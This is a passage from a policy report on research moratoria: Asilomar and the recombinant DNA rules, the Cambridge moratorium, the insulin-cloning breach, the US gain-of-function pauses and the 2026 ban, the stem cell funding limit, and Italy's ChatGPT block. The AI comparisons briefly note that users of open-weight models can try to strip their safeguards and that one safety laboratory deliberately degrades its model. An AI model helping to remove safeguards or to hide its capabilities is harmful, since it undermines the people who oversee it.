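if the safeguards fail independently. A laboratory that could not afford a better room could therefore reach the same level of safety with weaker bacteria.

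On the last morning of the Asilomar conference, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the full statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen complained that he had not seen the final wording. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. In May, the National Academy of Sciences approved a final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

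The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed maximum-security laboratory. They also classified bacteria and plasmids by safety. Each type of experiment required a minimum combination of containment and safety, and researchers could use a plasmid only after the NIH had certified it. Risky experiments that the halt had blocked could now go ahead in a more secure laboratory or with safer bacteria and plasmids.

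The guidelines were binding only on NIH-funded researchers. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found that scientists with private funding followed them voluntarily. He knew of no breaches of the original halt and only two confirmed breaches of the guidelines.

### Seven months in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The guidelines did not reassure everyone in Cambridge, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, but Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed doing the research in the city. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, so less risky work could continue.

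The council also asked for a citizens' board to examine the research. In a letter to the council, the city manager rejected filling it with supporters and opponents because he thought this would set the members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). Cambridge Day describes a board that included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

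The council extended the moratorium. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, called the extension "very important but largely symbolic", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*. He also pointed out that the building Harvard had chosen was 50 years old and full of ants, which he believed nobody could get rid of. His colleague Matthew Meselson did not object to giving the board a reasonable time to study the problem.

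In December the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some local conditions. In January Vellucci asked for another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The council unanimously adopted the board's recommendations in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for them. The ordinance, published by the Cambridge City Council, required each institution to write a manual of its procedures.

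The moratorium lasted seven months, but it probably delayed Harvard's riskier work by less, since the university still had to build its laboratory. In return, the city got rules the mayor could accept, and scientists no longer had to fear a new vote every few months.

### The insulin clones

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group and a team at the City of Hope hospital to clone the insulin gene, or grow copies of it in bacteria. They began with the rat gene. Diabetic patients at the time injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human gene might eventually produce a better version.

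The San Francisco team wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322. It was easier to work with than the certified plasmids, and its designers expected it to pass less readily between bacteria. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved it, subject to more safety data, but the NIH director also had to certify it and had not done so. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval through a chain of phone calls, took it as permission and started work.

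At a meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and his colleagues learned that pBR322 was not certified. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 2 March, Ullrich confirmed that one of them contained the rat insulin gene, which Cook-Deegan calls the first mammalian gene ever cloned. The department head, William Rutter, discussed the problem informally with an NIH deputy director, and Ullrich reportedly destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

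According to the university, the team then repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The team sent a paper to the journal *Science* three weeks later, on 9 May. The first attempt had taken about six weeks just to reach a confirmed clone. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the team had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

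A federal judge concluded in 1995 that the researchers had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA and published data from it. The ruling, which Cook-Deegan reprints, cites registered letters in which Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman recorded their decision to keep the DNA. It also relies on Walter Gilbert's comparison of Ullrich's notebook with the published fragments. Gilbert had led the rival Harvard group, but Ullrich agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

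The judge also found that money had influenced the decision. Goodman had offered the discovery to Eli Lilly and to Genentech, a young biotechnology company. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read, in part, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit reversed the finding of misconduct towards the patent office. It accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322, but held that the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent. The researchers therefore gave up their bacteria but probably kept what they had learned from them.

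The breach was harmless. Tests completed in May 1977 found that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest carriers available. Cook-Deegan considers it safer than pMB9, so the certification rule had directed researchers to the riskier plasmid while they waited for pBR322.

### How much time was lost

| Restriction | Work affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The 1974 halt | Two types of experiment, worldwide | 7 months |
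| Cambridge moratorium | P3 and P4 experiments in one city | 7 months |
| Wait for pMB9 after the January 1977 meeting | Cloning with that plasmid | 3 months |
| Wait for pBR322 after the same meeting | Cloning with that plasmid | Almost 6 months |
| Asilomar rules before they were substantially relaxed | Most recombinant DNA work, which became slower and more expensive | Almost 4 years |

These periods overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the delay. The halt was short, and the strict rules that followed probably held back more research, because many experiments needed scarce high-containment laboratories. None of these accounts includes a count of the experiments that researchers abandoned because they had no suitable laboratory.

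Some researchers also lost time even though they had followed the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to develop the guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the agency suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators then found that his laboratory had complied all along and that the document was missing because of a bureaucratic mix-up.

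It is harder to say who gained. If the 1995 ruling was right about the data, the San Francisco team saved several weeks by using DNA that competitors could not have used. The judge thought this might have helped the university apply for its patent first, but the appeals court called that speculation. The patent was of little use against Eli Lilly in any case. The courts held the relevant claims invalid because describing the rat gene did not amount to describing the human one. Genentech was the first to make human insulin in bacteria, using genes that chemists had built from scratch, and licensed its method to Lilly.

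### Why the rules were relaxed

According to Fredrickson, the NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978. By then, scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth had concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Researchers had also shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Johnson credits experts in infectious disease and containment, along with practical experience, for the relaxation of rules worldwide.

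Some of this evidence was already available in 1975. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments at Asilomar showing that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had included similar calculations in its report, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. When Anderson asked which members of the group had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. A meeting with more specialists in infection might have produced milder rules and spared researchers some of the years of delay that followed.

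Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA over several years, and scientists lobbied hard against them. The first cloned genes helped their case by shifting attention from possible dangers to visible benefits. None of the bills became law, so the NIH could revise its own guidelines as the evidence changed.

Congress had dealt differently with research on human fetuses, imposing a moratorium in 1974 until a national commission had reported. The regulations that followed prohibited federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless an ethics board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget in 1980 and no other board replaced it, so the temporary restriction became a ban on federal funding. Private clinics continued the research, but the government had lost its best means of supervising them.

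Detailed rules can also distort the work they cover. In 1979 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, proposed treating patients who had inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into their bone marrow cells. He offered to cut the DNA into fragments first to avoid review under the recombinant DNA guidelines. Cook-Deegan considers the fragmented version more dangerous and less likely to help patients. Cline eventually treated two patients abroad with intact recombinant DNA, without telling them or his collaborators. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

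### A cheap precaution or a needless delay

Defenders of the halt can argue that little research was lost. Suppose that the seven-month wait lost 7 units of useful research, and that an epidemic would do harm equal to losing 1 million units. The halt would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an epidemic by more than 7 in a million. Scientists in 1974 could not rule out a risk of that size. Fredrickson argues that it would be unfair to judge them by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared, which they could not have known.

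But the same calculation would justify halting almost any research for which someone can imagine a large enough disaster. The halt also has to reduce the risk, and it has to end. The biologists used their seven months to work out containment, which could have prevented an accident if the danger had been real. Without that work, they would have faced the same risk when the pause ended.

The claim that the halt won public trust is weaker. About five years of angry hearings, local restrictions and lawsuits followed the Asilomar conference. The scientists' warnings had helped alarm the public, and ordinary people had no vote at the conference. Cook-Deegan nevertheless considers the guidelines a remarkable success because most scientists respected them and the NIH updated them as knowledge grew. He thinks rigid laws would have been a serious error.

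Some of that success may have depended on luck. The insulin breach became public only in September 1977, months after Congress began debating its bills. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure could have led to stricter legislation, or that a prompt and open report could have shown that the system worked.

### Fifty years later, and the comparison with AI

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the conference's anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the original conference, told NPR that the scientists had been "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Taking responsibility*, an article published for the anniversary, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually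 made the public distrust them.

The anniversary agenda included AI, biological weapons and pathogen research, some of which the US government has paused in more recent years (Science History Institute, *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). The participants did not agree on a joint statement (Bossu 2025, *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*). A larger and more varied group probably represents the public better but is less likely to agree on a rule before the meeting ends.

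Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that people regularly ask whether new technologies, including AI, represent "another Asilomar moment". OpenAI restarted its paused projects by moving them into more isolated computer environments, much as the biologists restarted theirs in safer laboratories.

Getting everyone to stop modifying AI systems would be harder than halting the recombinant DNA experiments was. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the deferred experiments, and many depended on NIH grants. The largest AI companies raise their own money, and thousands of smaller developers can modify open-weight models without asking anyone, so a funding agency has little power over either group.

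The biologists also had little to sell when they agreed to stop. Within three years, Goodman was offering a cloned gene to two companies while trying to hide its origin. AI companies already sell products, so they have stronger reasons to refuse a pause or secretly break one.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Using weakened bacteria protects well against a researcher's carelessness, but much less against someone who wants to cause an epidemic and can choose a stronger strain. AI regulators have to consider deliberate misuse from the start, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

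## The US pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous

Biologists called the 1974 halt themselves, but since then the US government has twice stopped funding experiments that might make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. The first pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, covered three kinds of virus. The second began in May 2025 and covers far more of biology. Both times, officials defined the paused work by its possible results, and both definitions included research on treatments for diseases that were already killing people.

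### What the experiments are for

A gain of function is any change to an organism that gives it a new or stronger ability (U.S. Government, 2014). Researchers routinely make such changes to learn what a gene does. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on research that could be misused. In NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group wrote that the vast majority of these studies raise no significant concern. The dispute is about the few that could make a disease deadlier or more contagious.

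In late 2011, the public learned that two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed this advice, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

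Supporters of the research want to know which viruses might emerge in nature before they do. If one sample of bird flu has a worrying mutation and a second sample has another, a virus with both could appear in the wild. Studying the combination in a laboratory would show whether it can survive and how dangerous it is, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Governments could then prepare vaccines and drugs.

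Critics doubt that the experiments help much. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told reporters that they had done "almost nothing" to improve preparedness for a pandemic. He worries more about human mistakes than about faulty equipment, such as a laboratory worker unknowingly catching an altered virus and carrying it out of the building.

One accident could outweigh decades of benefit. Suppose a research programme saves 1,000 lives a year for 30 years, and an escaped virus would kill 10 million people. The programme would do more harm than good if its chance of causing that pandemic were above 0.3% over the 30 years, or about 1 in 10,000 each year. Supporters of the research can make a similar calculation. If the research reduced the yearly chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 1 in 10,000, that alone would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. Both sides are arguing about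 very small probabilities that are hard to measure.

### The pause of October 2014

In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported several safety lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they showed that even the best laboratories made serious mistakes.

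Scientists disagreed about whether to limit this research. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely. It added that risk-benefit analysis is unreliable because research often has unexpected results.

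On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would pause new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Covered work under government contracts had to stop, but researchers with existing grants could choose whether to stop. The pause did not apply to computer models, or to tests on natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

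The NIH first asked the leaders of 18 projects to assess whether the pause applied to them. The pause eventually covered 21 projects, ten of which later received money through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that eight flu projects and three MERS projects stayed on hold, and that the original 21 included attempts to develop better vaccines for seasonal flu.

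Some orders to stop research seemed broader than the policy. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, had to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. The following month, the government clarified that surveillance should continue unless it involved altering viruses in ways that made them more dangerous.

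### MERS and the problem with "mammals"

The MERS virus was still infecting people when the pause began, with a dozen new cases in the preceding weeks. Researchers had no small animal in which to test drugs and vaccines, because ordinary mice do not get sick from the virus. One solution is to study a form of the virus adapted to mice.

Mice are mammals, so a virus that makes them sicker fits the pause's definition, even if it is no more dangerous to people. The virologist Kanta Subbarao told the NSABB that the pause would stop this research, and questioned whether that was wise during an outbreak. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS at the University of Maryland, called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause.

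The NIH later exempted some of the MERS animal work, so the exemption clause let useful research resume, but only where officials accepted that it was urgent. Epstein points out that even necessary research did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy. That condition was reasonable for the pause of less than a year that the government had planned, but much less so for the actual pause, which lasted over three years.

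A definition limited to viruses that endanger people would have blocked fewer useful studies, but it would have been harder to apply, because adapting a virus to one species may change how it behaves in another. A rule against making AI models more dangerous could likewise block useful work at the safety laboratory in sample trial 2, which makes its model worse on purpose.

### The review and the system that replaced the pause

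The NIH commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to inform the new policy. Casagrande (2016) summarised the eight-month project in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team estimated the risk of accidents numerically, assessed the risk of theft and misuse partly numerically, and examined the benefits separately. They compared altered viruses with natural ones to estimate how much risk the alteration added. The comparison is useful because a laboratory that stops altering a virus may still keep the natural version, which can also escape.

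The NSABB's working group used the study in its draft report of May 2016. The group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: work that could produce a pathogen both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. It thought that some experiments should not go ahead, but wanted reviewers to judge each one individually. Existing rules did not cover all the research of concern, so the group recommended oversight of such work regardless of who funded it. It also suggested collecting data on laboratory accidents to help establish how often they happen.

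The whole process took three years and two months. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* notes that the decision may have come too late for some researchers, whose work was out of date by then.

The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services, introduced a system of case-by-case review. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the new system covered pathogens that researchers had enhanced and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous. A mouse-adapted MERS virus would need review only if it was likely to meet both conditions in people.

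The department's reviewers had to consider whether the research was scientifically sound and whether its benefits justified its risks. Researchers had to show that no safer method would work equally well. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls an earlier version of this condition the "No Blue Sky" principle. Creating a pathogen that would almost certainly never arise outside a laboratory adds a danger, and learning to fight it brings little benefit.

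Only a handful of projects went through this review. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, called the new system "just a way of regularizing the process" that had produced the exemptions. It required close review of a few projects and left most researchers alone, much like the regulator in the earlier example who exempted small adaptations and reviewed the rest.

Critics thought it was too lenient. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that it did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but thought that a review of this kind should reject such experiments. He saw a loophole in the condition about safer methods, because dangerous experiments are the only way to answer some questions. He also wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded work.

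### What COVID-19 changed

The COVID-19 pandemic made the argument fiercer. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others believe it came from infected animals at a market there. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* supports the market explanation and argues that nobody could readily have made the virus from any previously known one. On the other side, U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* questions how carefully the NIH reviewed research it funded in Wuhan. Lax review would be a serious failing, but it would not prove that the research caused the pandemic.

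Knowing where Covid-19 came from would not settle which experiments are worth the risk. Proof of a laboratory leak would show that the disaster critics fear can happen, while proof of a natural origin would strengthen the case for studying how animal viruses might change. But a leak in Wuhan would not make a tuberculosis study in Texas dangerous, and laboratories would still have accidents even if the virus came from a market.

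### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. It required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries, including China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

The 2025 order covers research on infectious agents or toxins if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, making the agent resistant to useful drugs, and changing which species it infects. A 2012 policy used a similar set of seven effects, but it applied to only 15 pathogens and toxins, while the 2025 order has no list of specific agents. The 2012 policy also required an assessment of risks and benefits rather than a halt.

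NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, gave researchers until the end of the month to identify any covered work that the agency had missed. NIH refused to consider exceptions for projects that met the definition, so researchers could no longer ask for one as the MERS teams could in 2014.

By late July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, reports that at least 22 of the suspended awards were for work on the disease, which kills about 1.3 million people a year. Twelve of these came under the clause on resistance to treatment. Research into how resistance arises can easily look like an attempt to create it. The group says most of the suspended studies were looking for the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade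 the immune system, while others aimed to weaken it.

The two sides describe differently how projects were chosen for the pause. The Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had judged safe. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH replied that it had asked staff for every project that might meet the definition, and that staff had "inappropriately" shortened the list. Both accounts can be true. An agency can reasonably pause too many projects at first, but only if it soon clears the harmless ones. The replacement policy was due in 2025 and appeared in July 2026.

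The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to complain that the orders had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. It warned that the suspensions could drive scientists out of their fields. The signatories included professional societies whose members depend on these grants, but such societies also know which experiments are routine. The signatories did not estimate how long the suspensions would delay any particular drug or test.

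### The replacement policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It is dated 20 July and came out on 28 July. The definition of such research now also covers work with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intends that outcome, and extends to diseases of animals and plants.

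| Rule | Agents covered | Result that triggers the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Worse disease or easier airborne spread in mammals | No new money, unless urgently necessary |
| 2017 review | Any enhanced pathogen | Likely uncontrollable spread and serious disease in people | Case-by-case decision |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any of seven outcomes, with significant consequences for society | Suspension, with no exceptions at the NIH |
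| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | The same outcomes, or a substantial risk of one | Ban, with review of "potential" cases |

A project is a "potential" case if it could lead to one of the outcomes. An agency can fund it once an independent review body confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. Researchers must also plan changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous.

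The boundary between the two categories is unclear. Research has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", whereas a "substantial risk" leads to a ban, but the policy gives no number for either. If experts put the chance at 5%, some might call that only non-trivial and others substantial, and whether the project was banned would depend on the word they chose. They would also have to agree on whether the consequences for society could be significant.

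If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) also warns institutions about the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless.

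These penalties make it harder to hide dangerous work. They also give honest researchers a reason to declare harmless projects as potentially dangerous, or to choose another subject. The extra declarations would slow the review body down, and the abandoned experiments would be hard to count because nobody would have applied to do them.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-time critic of this kind of research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no list can cover everything biologists might do, so grey areas need individual judgement. This is a good reason to review work on unlisted pathogens, though not necessarily to ban it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the ASM says the government should invest in safe facilities and training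 instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products and has officials weigh the benefits of research that contributes to them, but basic studies of resistance may be many years away from a product.

The ban has two large gaps. It does not apply to privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must report such work each year. It also allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list of concerns. A scientist can therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus but cannot use federal money to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor this area.

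NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The review body must also be in place before the suspension can end. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. By the earlier date, a tuberculosis study suspended in July 2025 would have waited about 16 months, longer than the government had originally planned for the entire 2014 pause.

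The NIH is also revising its ordinary safety rules. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, the agency proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of the 1974 halt with a policy covering all biohazards, and promised less red tape for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October to comment.

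## Two bans whose cost was measured: stem cells and ChatGPT in Italy

Research that a ban prevents leaves no record. Counting the research that continues does not show how much was lost, because a field can grow under a ban and still be far smaller than it would have been without one.

To estimate what would have happened, economists use a comparison group, a similar group of people or field of research that the ban did not affect. They assume that without the ban both would have changed in the same proportion. The effect of the ban is then

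(restricted group after / before) ÷ (comparison group after / before) − 1

Suppose a restricted field produced 100 papers a year before a ban and 120 after it, while a comparison field went from 100 to 200. The effect is 1.2 ÷ 2 − 1 = −0.4, a 40% loss relative to the comparison field, even though the restricted field grew.

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups followed similar trends before the ban and it did not indirectly affect the comparison group. The ban should also come as a surprise, because people change their plans early if they expect a ban. Researchers have used the method to study a US limit on stem cell funding and Italy's block on ChatGPT.

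### The stem cell limit of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and scientists hoped they would lead to new treatments. Researchers had to destroy a human embryo to start a new line, which is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory.

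Since 1995, Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on newer ones. *International Stem Cell Collaboration* puts the number of eligible lines at 21. States, companies and private donors could still pay for work on any line.

The policy therefore limited one source of money, and it also allowed the first federal grants in the field. But the previous administration had led scientists to expect more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, making them a poor basis for treatments. Laboratories that used newer lines also had to keep that work physically separate from anything the government paid for. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting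 his "effort in this field" because it took time and resources away from other work.

### How far US research fell behind

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both were breakthroughs of 1998 and seemed about equally important at the time, but RNA interference faced no new restrictions. Their methods differ so much that laboratories could not easily switch between them.

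The study began with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, which an NIH report had listed shortly before Bush's decision, and 51 on RNA interference. Furman and his colleagues counted the papers that cited them between 1996 and 2007. Scientists normally cite the work they build on, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on research. The team compared changes in American and foreign citations to the stem cell papers, then made the same comparison for RNA interference to remove trends that affected both fields, such as the growth of science outside the United States.

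They repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups. The table shows how far US follow-on research was above or below the expected level.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

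The August decision can't explain much of the fall in 2001, because a project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. They acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may also have discouraged research in the following years.

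By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this does not prove a full recovery. The estimate for that year was still 21% below the expected level, with a margin of error from about 48% below to 20% above.

The authors distrust the comparison with other stem cell research, which uses adult or animal cells, because scientists could move into it from the restricted field. But such moves would have raised US output in the comparison group and made the loss look larger, and this comparison shows a smaller gap. The smaller gap is easier to explain if the policy also discouraged other stem cell work, or if the US was falling behind in stem cell research for other reasons. In the second case, the 59% figure is too high.

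A relative measure can also exaggerate a loss when work moves abroad. Suppose the US and the rest of the world would each have produced 100 papers, but 20 of the American ones move overseas. US output relative to the rest of the world is then 33% lower (80 papers against 120), though the US has lost only 20% of its papers and the world total is unchanged. Furman and colleagues found no significant rise in foreign stem cell research relative to RNA interference research, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

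### Who replaced the money

Rich universities could replace federal money most easily. At the 25 top-ranked US research universities, follow-on work declined in 2002 and 2003, then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given the institute about $50 million by 2006. Americans could also work with partners in countries with looser rules, and papers they wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

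State governments helped later, after the recovery had begun. New Jersey became the first to fund research projects in December 2005. State support reached $250 million in 2007, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). Research became concentrated in the states that paid for it, with California accounting for 30% of publications and Massachusetts for 12%. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* notes that state funding for stem cell research partly exceeded the NIH's.

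Vakili and his co-authors doubt that the US lost much overall. They counted papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of tracing citations, and found 1,847 from 1999 to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and more than their 29% share of other stem cell papers. They found a short lag in the early 2000s and no significant effect on total US output after it.

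What researchers counted explains some of this disagreement. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, point out that earlier researchers saw a US decline when they counted papers citing Thomson's 1998 article, but not when they counted papers that derived or used human embryonic stem cells. Scientists can cite Thomson without working on these cells.

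Moon and Cho divided 993 papers by subject. The US share of papers on deriving new stem cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005. Over the same period, its share rose from 25% to 32% for papers on how the cells specialise, and to 33% for papers on medical uses. Only 94 of the papers were about deriving lines, so a few more or fewer would have changed the result noticeably. But the pattern fits the policy, which withheld money from new lines and did not restrict most other work.

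Together the studies suggest a delay of a few years, with the largest losses in deriving new stem cell lines and at universities without wealthy donors. Countries that restricted the research itself seem to have lost more. Scientists who lose federal grants can look for private donors, but private money doesn't help where the research is illegal. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, where laws or cultural norms constrained work on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists there contributed to 11% of the papers in that field, compared with 25% in RNA interference and 28% in other stem cell research.

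### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023 stopped people from using an AI system, not from modifying one. On 30 March the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy (Garante Privacy, 2024). *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (D'Emilio and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the order followed a data breach.

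The authority found no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train the model, according to Mondaq, and objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also worried about children, because OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 but the company did not check ages. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reports that OpenAI had 20 days to describe its response or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy but maintained that it followed privacy law, according to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).

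On 12 April the authority published its conditions for restoring the service in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to:

- explain how it used personal data, and show this notice to people in Italy before they signed up
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
- let people have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
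- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- ask users their age.

A public information campaign and stronger age checks could follow later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The block ended quickly because the conditions were specific and OpenAI could meet them without a scientific breakthrough.

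### What happened to Italian programmers

Italy's block on ChatGPT gave economists a good natural experiment because it came suddenly and programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public action.

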